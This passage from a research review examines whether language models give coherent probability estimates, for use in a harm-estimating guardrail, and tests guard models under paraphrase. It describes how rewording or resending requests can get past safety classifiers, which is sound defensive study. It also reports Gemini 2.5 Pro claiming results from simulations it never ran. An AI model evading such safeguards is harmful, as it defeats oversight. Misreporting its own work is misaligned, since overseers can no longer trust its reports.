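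For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that Andrews and Sarkar used for most of their experiments, the average profit was 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 combinations of stock and date, and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005. Average profit differed about a hundredfold across the 15 models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least, with an average profit of 0.199.

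Incoherence grew when the questions had more logical links. In one experiment, the model received data for two stocks and also gave probabilities for joint events, such as both stocks falling sharply. Adding the joint events raised the average profit by 0.0024. Some increase is almost inevitable, because extra questions can only add opportunities for a trader. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about single outcomes and four about joint outcomes. In one kind of set, the joint outcomes added up exactly to one of the single outcomes. Profits were higher for those sets, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. This is a problem for any estimator that has to combine many statements about a user, an answer and its consequences.

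The experimenters also added short, irrelevant notes from the person asking, and at least six of the seven notes increased incoherence, in some cases by an order of magnitude. In one note, the person mentioned having drunk coffee that morning, and in another, that their phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of about 70%.

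A note like this could legitimately change a forecast, since there may be a reason for optimism about a stock. But the same note accompanied every question in a set, so the answers should still have been consistent with each other. A plausible explanation is that the number 70 pulled each answer towards it, which raises both the probability of an event and that of its negation. Chatbot users often add remarks about things like coffee or a battery, and a guardrail that reads the whole message would have to ignore them.

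Relevant information did not always reduce incoherence. Adding a table of how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced it. Telling the model to count those frequencies itself and adjust them by judgment increased it considerably, and so did adding a news headline about the company.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, and averaging the repetitions removed little of the error. Because the experiment repeated each question word for word, it does not show how much of the incoherence would disappear in an average over paraphrases.

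Listing all 14 events in a single query did remove nearly all of the profit, leaving an amount about the size of the rounding error. The model could evidently produce coherent answers when the events were listed together, but it did not give those same answers when asked about the events one by one.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found profits of 0.007 to 0.008. Researchers can check the coherence of those forecasts now, without waiting to see whether they are accurate. They could do the same with estimates for a catastrophe that has never happened.

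### An event and its negation

Some commercial systems already return a probability instead of text. TypeSafe's Jev takes a description of a case and a question about it, such as whether a claim is supported, and returns the probability of "yes". TypeSafe says it trained Jev for calibrated decisions, which makes Jev closer in form to a harm estimator than a chatbot is. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba.

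One test used 160 short texts, 100 about whether one sentence follows from another and 60 about medical research questions. Exactly one of three labels applied to each text. The test included three questions about each label: whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. The probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should sum to 1.

| System and method | Average error in the sum | Average sum | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 50% |
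|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of the word "yes" | 0.293 | 0.74 | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability written as a number | 0.122 | 1.05 | 12% |

The second and third rows come from the same network. For one row, the experimenters measured the probability that its next word would be "yes" rather than "no". For the other, they asked it to write down a probability. The first method gave sums that were too low, with both the statement and its negation below 50% in 196 of 480 pairs, while the second gave sums that were slightly too high. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from how testers extract a probability, and a bad result with one method doesn't prove that the network contains no better estimate.

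Jev's error was about five times what its variation between identical requests would explain. Most of it came from giving too high a probability to whichever single label the question named. The probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. The errors were largest where Jev was unsure. They averaged 0.142 when its first answer was between 30% and 70%, and 0.018 when that answer was within 10 points of 0% or 100%.

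The experiment also included a kind of paraphrase test. "The label is not X" and "the label is Y or Z" describe the same event, because the question said that exactly one of the three labels applied. Jev's answers to the two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average, and Qwen3.8-27B's, by the next-word method, differed by 0.106. Jev's negation error was about the same size as its difference between the two descriptions, so Li and colleagues accept that part of the error may be sensitivity to wording rather than a specific problem with "not". They had no separate set of paraphrases to test this.

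*JevBench* gives some support to that interpretation. Both answers were above 0.5 or both were below it in 87% of failed tests where a fixed template produced the negation, compared with 51% of those where the negation was in more natural English.

Ordinary language models make similar errors about everyday events. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the probabilities of success and failure. The average sum was above 100% for 14 models, by 4 to 17 percentage points, and below 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 5 and 8 points. When the scenario stated the relevant probability, every model repeated it correctly and the error disappeared. Coherence on questions that supply the probability is therefore not evidence of coherence on questions that require judgment. However,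 Li and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-5 followed the negation rule almost perfectly.

This error varied more between models than between languages. Across 17 models and six languages, its standard deviation was 7.2 points between models and 1.5 points between languages for a single model. Each error is an average over 60 scenarios, so a translation that raised the estimate for one scenario and lowered it for another could leave the average unchanged.

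Scientist AI would not receive the training that turns a network into a chatbot, but leaving out that training would not be enough to make its estimates coherent. Cho and Koshiyama compared nine Qwen and Llama models before and after chatbot training. The training had a large effect, lowering the sums by 6 to 16 points for all five Qwen models and raising them by 15 to 41 points for all four Llama models. But the models were often incoherent before this training too, with average errors from −34 to +16 points.

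### Conjunctions, entailments and evidence

Models do better on rules that only require one answer to be no larger than another. In the o1-mini results, entailment and conjunction failed about half as often as negation and paraphrase. These rules are also easier to satisfy. If a model gives 60% to A and 50% to B, any answer from 10% to 50% for "A and B" is within the bounds, including many that conflict with its other estimates. In JevBench, no answer could have violated the lower bound for a conjunction in 84% of the tests, because it was 0 or less, or the upper bound for a disjunction in 76%, because it was 1 or more.

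JevBench includes questions about thresholds, where exceeding a higher threshold can never be more probable than exceeding a lower one. One model's probabilities followed this rule in 21% of the tests and another's in 96%. Similarly, a label can never be more probable than an event it entails. In *Beyond Calibration*, Jev broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of the checks, and Qwen3.8-27B, using the next-word method, did so in 14.5%.

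OptimismBench found few conjunction errors. In English, three of five models made none, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 5% of the comparisons and Mistral Large failed 10%. Across ten languages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made errors only in Japanese, at a rate of 5%, while Gemini Flash 3's error rate ranged from 0 to 5% and Haiku's from 5 to 15%. The test had only ten sets of questions per language, and the rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each is based on about 20 comparisons. A model with a true error rate of 10% would have about a 12% chance of making no errors in 20 independent comparisons.

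The same models did much worse on what Cho and Koshiyama call dose-response questions. The reversal rate was 28% to 33% for the five models in English, and 26% to 47% for the three models tested in all ten languages. These reversals probably don't violate the entailment rule, though they would be alarming for a guardrail if they did. The paper describes each item as a four-step ladder of evidence, on which the probability should rise or fall as the evidence gets stronger. Each step changes the context but not the event, and the entailment rule applies only to events in a fixed context.

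Suppose the ladder concerns a student who has completed five, ten, fifteen or twenty practice papers. Most people would expect the chance of passing to rise at each step, but a forecaster could coherently give a lower chance after twenty papers, on the view that a student who needs that many is struggling. The reversal rate therefore measures both disagreement with the test writers about the evidence and scatter in the answers. Even modest scatter could produce many reversals. If the right answer rises by 3 percentage points at each step, and each answer has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, about 30% of neighbouring pairs of answers will be in the wrong order.

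Reversals caused by scatter would still be a problem, since a guardrail near its limit could release an answer after receiving information that makes the answer more dangerous. But they shouldn't count as proof that a model breaks the probability axioms a third of the time.

A similar doubt applies to an entailment test in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026). The test uses questions that take two steps to answer. It requires a model's confidence in answering the full question correctly to be no higher than its confidence in answering the second step correctly when given the result of the first. This is a sensible expectation because the full question is normally harder. However, it follows from the probability axioms only if answering the full question correctly guarantees answering the second step correctly. The two are separate attempts, so a model could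 get the full question right and the second step wrong.

### Why one benchmark found consistency largely mature

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. In their benchmark, Prophet Arena, models forecast events from Kalshi, a prediction market. They judged that most models' logical consistency and robustness to prompt variations were "already reliable and largely mature".

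Two checks measured logical consistency. The first requires probabilities to sum to 1, within a small tolerance, when exactly one of several outcomes must happen, such as one team winning a championship. All 21 models and variants scored between 0.993 and 0.996 out of 1. The second requires that an outcome be no more probable than any outcome it entails. For example, a bitcoin price above $220,000 cannot be more probable than one above $200,000. Scores on this check ranged from 0.901 to 0.999.

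The disagreement with the other studies seems to come mostly from how the questions were asked. In Prophet Arena, a model forecasts all of an event's outcomes from one shared context, apparently in a single reply. Because the competing teams or rising price levels appear together, the model can adjust its probabilities to be consistent. The context also normally includes current market prices, which traders have already pushed towards consistency, so a model that stays close to those prices will be mostly consistent too. The result agrees with that of Andrews and Sarkar, who found almost no incoherence when one query listed every event.

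Listing questions together does not always help, however. When Li and colleagues put all ten of their questions about a text into a single request to Jev, in shuffled order, its negation error stayed at 0.064. Jev's architecture is secret, so the reason is unknown. Jev may answer each question without using the others, whereas GPT-OSS-120B can reason about the whole list before it writes any numbers.

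Coherence is usually harder for a guardrail, because requests arrive separately and the Predictor keeps no memory between queries. Prophet Arena's scores are good evidence that current models understand the coherence rules, but not that their answers to separate queries follow them.

Prophet Arena's evidence on prompt variations is even weaker for this purpose. Yang and colleagues tried a shorter prompt, a longer one and one that another model had rewritten, and the average squared error changed by no more than about 0.01 for each of five models. But individual forecasts can change a lot while the average error stays the same. Suppose two events both happen, and a model gives them probabilities of 30% and 60% with one prompt but 60% and 30% with another. The average squared error is 0.325 both times, although each forecast moved by 30 percentage points.

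They also asked models for the probability of "no" as well as "yes", and averaged the two estimates. This improved calibration for four of the five models, which they took as a sign that models are too confident in "yes" outcomes. Averaging would have changed nothing if the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had already summed to one.

### Harm and probabilities below 1%

The models in these experiments forecast news, weather, stock returns and everyday plans, or judged short texts. A few questions concerned bad events, such as Zhu and Griffiths's question about a major terrorist attack in the United States. No experiment asked for the probability that releasing an answer would lead to harm, or required a model to predict what a reader might do with a set of instructions.

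Nor did any of the experiments separately measure coherence below 1%, where many harm estimates would lie.

- Cho and Koshiyama chose scenarios for which a reasonable estimate would be between 20% and 80%, and accepted only whole percentages.
- Among the rarest events in the stock experiments were joint ones, such as two stocks both falling by more than one standard deviation. Their probability would be about 2.5% if the returns were independent and normally distributed.
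- Jev reports probabilities in steps of 0.01, and none of its 4,320 yes/no answers was below 0.01. It therefore could not distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%.
- Prophet Arena's models often gave extreme forecasts, but its consistency scores do not separate them from the rest.

Andrews and Sarkar's profit measure depends on absolute differences in probability, so it gives paraphrases rated 5% and 0.5% the same score as paraphrases rated 50% and 45.5%. A model could have an excellent score even if its estimates for every rare event varied tenfold across paraphrases.

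In the one result that Li and colleagues reported in log-odds, Jev's estimate for a statement differed by an average of 0.41 from the estimate implied by its answer to the negation, compared with 2.15 for Qwen3.8-27B's next-word probabilities. If Jev's errors were independent and normally distributed, with no shared bias, 0.41 would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.36 per answer. In the earlier calculation, a user who tried 1,000 wordings almost never got past a guardrail with noise of 0.3, but succeeded 38% of the time with noise of 0.5. A standard deviation of 0.36 would therefore be fairly encouraging for a harm estimator, but it is only a rough guide, because Jev's errors do have a shared bias, adding "not" is different from rewording a request, and all of Jev's answers were between 1% and 99%.

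## Tests of whether estimates agree with their parts and with new evidence

The Scientist AI Predictor would often estimate harm using intermediate statements, such as "the user is malicious", and would have to revise its estimate as a conversation went on. If its estimate for a whole question was inconsistent with its estimates for the parts, or changed too much or too little in response to new evidence, the guardrail's verdict could depend on how someone divided up or presented a request. This could happen even if the Predictor gave every simple paraphrase the same estimate. Experimenters have tested current language models for both kinds of failure.

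### The whole question and its parts

The test closest to the Scientist AI design is the one that Potash published in October 2026. It checks the law of total probability in cases where the model has to infer the intermediate fact from records. The model receives the records and answers several questions in separate calls: the probability of an event X, the probability of each possible state z of the unstated fact, and the probability of X given each state. No call contains the answers to the others. With two states, the residual is

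r = logit P(X) − logit [ P(z₁) × P(X | z₁) + P(z₂) × P(X | z₂) ].

One item concerns a fictional textile plant that may close by the end of the year. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Careful sources, which make up 65% of all sources, are right 85% of the time, and careless ones 55%. Two of three sources report that the plant will stay open, among them the Vigoum Gazette. The unstated fact is whether the Gazette is careful. Given all the records, the exact probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 probability of closing if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so

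P(closes) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

If a model got everything right except that it gave a probability of 0.4 that the Gazette was careful, its parts would imply 0.270, for a residual of 0.18 in log-odds. The error about the Gazette would be much larger, at 0.65, but most of it disappears in the sum because the two probabilities being weighted, 0.114 and 0.374, are fairly close. In harm questions, more of the error can carry through to the estimate. In the cleaning-products example, harm was 100 times as probable with a malicious user as with a benign one. Doubling the probability of malice from 1% to 2% is an error of 0.70 in log-odds, and it changes the harm estimate by 0.41.

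Other items involve a faulty pump with three possible causes, a table of battery tests, and invented people and companies, with claims about them that are true only if several sub-claims are true. Most come in two versions, one that states every probability and one that uses words such as "usually". Potash generated the records from known probabilities, so every question has an exact right answer, and the test can measure coherence and accuracy separately.

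### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

A residual can arise because a model's answers vary with wording or because its judgments conflict regardless of wording. To tell which, Potash gave the models some items in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the three residuals for one item were 0.4, −0.4 and 0, they would average to zero, and the problem would be rewording noise. If they were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the noise would be small, but the conflict would appear in every wording.

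An average of three noisy residuals will rarely be exactly zero, so the method subtracts the noise that is left in the average:

(persistent incoherence)² = mean of (average residual)² − (rewording noise)² / 3.

Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The table gives the results in log-odds, except for the last two columns.

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer | Parts closer to the truth than the direct answer |
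|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 | 39% |
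| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 | 44% |

The two best models were nearly coherent. On the probability scale, their direct answers differed by less than two percentage points on average from the answers implied by their estimates of the parts. Persistent incoherence was clearly above zero for DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, though it was small for GPT-6.1 Sol.

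Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual and similar noise. With noise of about 0.5, even a perfectly coherent model's residuals, averaged over three wordings, would typically be about 0.3 from zero. GLM's averages were hardly further from zero than that, but Gemini's were typically 0.4 away. Averaging GLM's estimates over more wordings would therefore remove most of its incoherence, while Gemini's estimates would still contradict each other.

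A fixed correction would not help much either, because for most of the models nearly all of the persistent incoherence varied from item to item. Subtracting 0.3, for example, works only if a model's direct answers are always 0.3 higher than its parts imply. The small tendencies shared across items also differed in direction between models. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items (its median residual was 0.013) but consistently incoherent on a few, which is a problem for a safeguard because an attacker could probe for those few.

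The models had little trouble with the textile plant, the pump and the batteries when the item stated every probability. Claims made of several sub-claims were harder. Even with every probability stated, the mean residual on these was 0.38 for Haiku and 0.23 for Grok, though only 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol. With verbal descriptions instead, Haiku's residual rose to 0.80 and Gemini's rose from 0.17 to 0.64. DeepSeek's persistent incoherence remained even when the item gave every probability, at 0.36 compared with 0.19 on verbal items, although both figures are uncertain. A real harm estimate would resemble the verbal items more than those with stated probabilities, because nobody supplies the probability that, for example, a user will misread an answer.

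### Acting on a battery and observing one

The battery items give the model a table of batteries from an older and a newer production line, charged slowly or fast. The model must predict what would happen if a technician imposed slow charging on a randomly chosen battery. This is relevant to the guardrail because its comparison of release with abstention concerns the effect of setting the output, not what usually follows a release.

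All seven models nearly always gave estimates that agreed with their own answers for the parts. The two exceptions were on the same item. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the share of slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity. But technicians had used slow charging mostly on the older line, whose slowly charged batteries did better, so a randomly chosen battery would keep its capacity with probability 0.605 if it were charged slowly. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. Both models had answered every part correctly.

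This is encouraging, although the comparison covers only five items with complete tables. In a guardrail, the equivalent mistake would be to rate an answer safe because the system normally releases such answers to people who use them safely.

### Averaging over parts did not make answers more accurate

In every model, answers with larger residuals tended to have larger errors. The rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer ranged from 0.40 to 0.62, and answers with residuals above 0.5 had two to five times the average error of those with residuals below 0.1. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be near the truth. Still, a guardrail can calculate a residual without knowing the outcome, so it could withhold an answer or ask for human review when the residual is large.

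Knowing which of the two estimates to trust is harder. The answer implied by the parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Using the implied answer reduced the average error for three models, by at most 0.07. When the residual was large, the implied answer was closer in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. DeepSeek's mistakes in those cases were mainly about the intermediate fact.

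This is a concern for Scientist AI because averaging over the Explainer's statements relies on the Predictor's estimates for those statements. If those estimates are no better than the Predictor's direct estimate, averaging can replace one mistake with several. Using the average would also settle any disagreement between it and the direct estimate without showing which was right.

The result is weaker evidence against the Explainer than it looks. The models could reason before they answered, so they may have already worked through the parts before giving a "direct" answer. The direct answers that Bengio and colleagues want to improve come from a single pass through a network. Also, Potash chose the intermediate fact in advance, while training would reward an Explainer for finding useful ones. A fairer comparison would average single-pass answers over statements chosen by a trained Explainer.

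In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on evidence that arrived over several turns. The larger models were better at inferring the hidden facts, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the outcome. A model may therefore have a good estimate of whether a user is malicious and fail to use it when asked about the harm.

Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, and within each model, the wording that led to more reasoning did not make the estimates more or less coherent. These results compare different amounts of reasoning, so they do not show that a model would be as coherent with none.

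### How far the results carry over to harm estimates

Potash kept only items for which the correct probabilities of the event and the intermediate fact were both between 0.1 and 0.9. Outside that range, almost any model would look coherent on an ordinary probability scale. The method also treats every answer below 1% as 1%, so it provides little evidence about the small probabilities that a harm guardrail depends on. No item concerned the harm from releasing an answer, and none of the models had received Scientist AI's training.

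A gap of 0.35 in log-odds, the size of Haiku's persistent incoherence, separates 50% from 59%, or 1% from about 1.4%. With the guardrail's threshold α at 0.5, this gap would use up 70% of the margin. Nobody has shown that gaps stay the same size at risks as low as 1%, and they could be larger, since a model has seen fewer cases of rare events.

The rewording was also very mild: the three versions differed only in their opening words, while a hostile user can change the whole request. But the noise figures probably overstate the effect of those few words. The test never repeated an identical prompt, so the figures include any variation the models would have shown without rewording. They also combine the scatter in the direct answer with the scatter in the parts. In the earlier calculation, a guardrail with noise of 0.3 almost never failed against 1,000 random rewordings, and one with noise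 of 0.7 nearly always did. The figures here, from 0.16 to 0.64, cover most of that range, so the choice of model could matter a great deal.

### Moving by the right amount

Bayes' rule connects a model's estimates before and after it receives new evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured this with what they call the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. For two competing possibilities, they compared

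expected update = ln [ P(evidence | first) / P(evidence | second) ]

with the observed update, the change in ln [ P(first) / P(second) ] once the evidence is in the text. The coefficient is the correlation between the two. In one example, the possibilities are that someone's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that they prefer reading social observers. The experimenters took each probability from the model's probability of writing the relevant words.

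Over 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation coefficients ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and rose with model size. Correlation does not measure whether the updates are large enough, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. Every model moved too little, and the best moved about 0.48 for each unit of expected update. For example, suppose a clue is 7.4 times as common among malicious users as among benign ones, which is an expected update of 2. The clue should raise the probability of malice from 1% to 6.9%, but a model that moved 0.48 times as far would raise it only to 2.6%.

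There are reasons to give this shortfall less weight than the correlation. Any noise in the measured expected updates makes the slope look flatter than it is. The largest model had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and none of the models had received chatbot training. The method also treats the probability that somebody will write a sentence as a degree of belief that the sentence is true. Contextualisation in the Scientist AI design is meant to keep the two separate.

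Newer models do much better when they can reason and the problem supplies the numbers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built a game in which a model has to identify an invented protein from up to six experiments. The model receives the starting probabilities and exact rules for how each kind of protein behaves, which together determine the correct posterior after every result. Models that had to answer immediately ended up giving the correct protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian would. Three open-weight models came close to the exact posterior when reasoning was switched on.

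In a harder version, no simple formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian. Extra computation can evidently fix much of the incoherence when it is clear what to compute. A guardrail would first have to work out the rules, because requests don't come with a table of how malicious users behave.

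### The same estimate can rest on different amounts of evidence

A paraphrase test compares two estimates at one moment, but Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Same Answer, Different Future* that two presentations of the same evidence can produce equal estimates at first and different ones after new evidence arrives. They gave models the results of 64 coin tosses, either listed one by one or summarized as the number of heads and tails. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far the estimate moved, which shows how many tosses' worth of weight the model gave the earlier evidence.

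Suppose half of the first 64 tosses were heads, and 12 of the next 16 are heads. An exact Bayesian who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely would raise the probability of heads from 50% to 55%. An observer who treated the old evidence as only 9 tosses would raise it to 65%, and one who treated it as 151 would raise it to 52%.

Those last two weights are the extremes that the experimenters measured for a summary of 64 tosses across nine open-weight models. When the same tosses were written out as a list, the models gave them the weight of 20 to 53 tosses. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones, and gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight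 near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

The operator of a guardrail that reads a user's history would face the same choice, although conversations are very different from coin flips. The operator might store 64 earlier requests in full or replace them with a summary to save space. The two versions could then give the same harm estimate at first but different estimates after one suspicious message. Testers would miss this if they compared only the first estimates, so they should also give both versions the same new evidence and compare the results.

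### Drift without new evidence

Since an exact predictor's current estimate is already the average of its possible later ones, it cannot expect the estimate to move in a particular direction. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this by checking whether a model's starting belief predicts which way its belief moves as it reasons. They fitted the line

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant.

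The Martingale Score, M, should be zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. If the estimates for two questions start at 70% and 30% and M is 0.1, the gap between them grows on average from 40 points to 44 in one step of reasoning.

The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject in which a single model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.04 per step on forecasting questions and 0.10 on contested opinions from an internet debating forum. Setups with higher scores tended to make less accurate forecasts. If the same thing happened with two wordings of one request, reasoning would widen a small initial difference between them. The experiment did not test that, because it compared different questions.

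One weakness is that a second model, usually GPT-4o, judged the beliefs from the written reasoning. People often begin an argument tentatively and end it firmly, and a model that copied this style would get a positive score even if its underlying estimate never moved. Random errors by the judge would push the score the other way, since a starting belief that the judge rated too high would appear to fall later. The tested models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are also old now.

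Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, avoided the need for a judge by using multiple-choice questions and reading each option's probability directly from the network. They had two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, answer the same question many times in a row with the earlier answers in view. Any one answer could shift the probabilities for the next, but these shifts should cancel out when averaged over many runs. Instead, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled.

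The probabilities that the models settled on were not always better. On a set of common-sense questions, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 78% of the time when asked normally, but only 50% of the time when it produced a run of answers. Starting the run with five answers that the model had given to the ordinary question restored its accuracy to 78% and reduced the drift. Kim and colleagues also trained the models to match their early predictions to their later ones. This nearly removed the drift and often, but not always, improved calibration.

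### Beliefs that hold up and beliefs that don't

Two beliefs can be equally strong, yet one may weaken more easily. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) consider the other statements that a model does not reject. They define a belief's stability as the share of those statements that, if assumed true, would leave the belief above a threshold. For example, a model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rate "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo less stable.

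These probabilities came from small classifiers, called probes, that read the internal activity of 12 open-weight models, not from numbers the models stated. For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of the statement pairs tested were exactly coherent, though most were close. The typical adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was 1.5 percentage points for the locations of cities and about 5 or 6 points for medical uses of drugs and definitions of words. A 5-point adjustment is modest for a probability of 80%, but it could reduce a 1% risk to zero.

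The experimenters then matched beliefs of equal strength and had a simulated user dispute them three times. The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, although the difference was clearly above zero in only 11. This weakly suggests that a single confident estimate can fail to show how easily a persistent user might shift it. A good predictor should usually move very little when a user merely disagrees, because an objection is not the same as evidence.

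### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found evidence that a language model has some stable estimate behind its answers, although the results so far might suggest that each question produces a new one. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of deception, and social science experiments with unknown results. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, some probabilities and others decisions. They then checked whether a single hidden number per case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict outputs they had held back.

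In the most capable models, the hidden number predicted which of two cases would get the higher answer about 80% to 95% of the time. Asking the best models for a probability captured over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were much less predictable.

The decision tasks expressed the same threshold in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability is above 20%, to treat missing a true case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or to act if it would accept a bet that wins four units or loses one. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. The thresholds went as low as 5%, so they came closer to the range a guardrail needs than most of the other experiments did.

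The hidden number can predict the order of a model's answers well even if the probabilities are incoherent. It would predict them just as well, for example, if the model inflated all of its small probabilities in the same way. The description of the patient or the game also stayed the same while the question changed. In a guardrail, this is like rewording the harmful event or the decision rule, which the designers control. Users reword the request, which is like describing the patient differently.

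Smolin and Wilder also looked at how much the belief changed between runs with identical text. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several separate pieces of reasoning about a case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A guardrail that used one run per request could therefore give different verdicts on the same text, and a user could get a blocked request allowed by sending it again.

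## Tests of safety classifiers and refusals under paraphrase and translation

Researchers have tested guard models and trained refusals with many kinds of rewording, including full paraphrases, translations, odd styles and hypothetical questions. This is a much wider range than they have tried on probability estimates. Like the Predictor, these safeguards are neural networks that have to recognise the same meaning in different words, though they don't estimate the probability of harm.

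### Guard models and paraphrased replies

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested two sizes each of three open-weight guard models, LLaMA Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. Each model estimates the probability that a chatbot's reply is safe. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote replies to prompts from a hate-speech dataset, paraphrased the replies, and judged which paraphrases had kept the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos counted a reply as flipped if the probability for at least one paraphrase fell on the other side of 50% from the original's.

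Among replies that a guard model first scored at 25% or less, which indicates confidence that they were unsafe, 36% to 75% flipped to safe when reworded, depending on the model. Among replies first scored at 75% or more, fewer than 1% flipped in any model. The first result is worrying because rewording can often get a reply past a guard model that would have firmly blocked the original.

The 36% to 75% range probably comes from very few replies. Pinneri and Louizos don't report the size of each group, but the percentages look like fractions of small numbers (35.71% is 5 in 14, and 53.12% is 17 in 32). A rate of 0.06% in the safe group requires at least 1,500 replies. This imbalance may explain part of the difference, because if nearly all replies score as safe, one that scores as unsafe may be an outlier whose paraphrases score as safe. The measure also rises with the number of paraphrases,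 since one flip is enough for a reply to count.

The paraphrase filter was fairly weak too. On 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were rated equivalent. Its precision passed 90% only when it accepted nothing below 98% confidence, and then it missed 93% of the true paraphrases. The problem was probably smaller in practice, because only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, while a model asked to paraphrase usually succeeds. If 80% of the paraphrases were genuine and the filter's error rates stayed the same, 96% of those it accepted would be genuine. That estimate may be too high, because a failed paraphrase is harder to spot than an unrelated sentence.

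Some of the flips may also be reasonable. One guard model gave 50% to "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" and 2% to "They should go back to their own country". The second sentence is a familiar taunt, so there is reason for a model that detects hateful text to score it lower.

A smaller test, which used hand-checked paraphrases of a harmless refusal, avoids most of these doubts. The larger LLaMA Guard gave every version an average score above 95%. Despite these high averages, "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" scored 96 percentage points away from the standard refusal in at least one conversation.

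### Training guard models to score paraphrases alike

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give every paraphrase of a reply the same score. For each set of paraphrases, they calculated a target from the model's own scores and penalised each score's distance from it during training. This method needed no human labels, but the choice of target mattered a great deal.

When the target was the mean, the models' scores drifted towards "safe", in some cases until the confidently unsafe group was empty. Flips became rarer, but accuracy on a benchmark with human labels fell. A likely reason is that most scores were already high. If a harmful reply scores 10% safe in one wording and 90% in three others, the mean is 70%, so training teaches the model to label as safe the one wording it had correctly labelled unsafe. Using the median, which would be 90% here, also reduced accuracy.

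They propose a skew-aware target instead. They convert the scores to log-odds and check whether they are lopsided. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score much less safe, the target is the 75th, and otherwise it is about the 40th. This follows the main cluster of scores while leaning slightly towards caution. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on average, and the flip rate, averaged over three score groups, fell from 36% to 15%.

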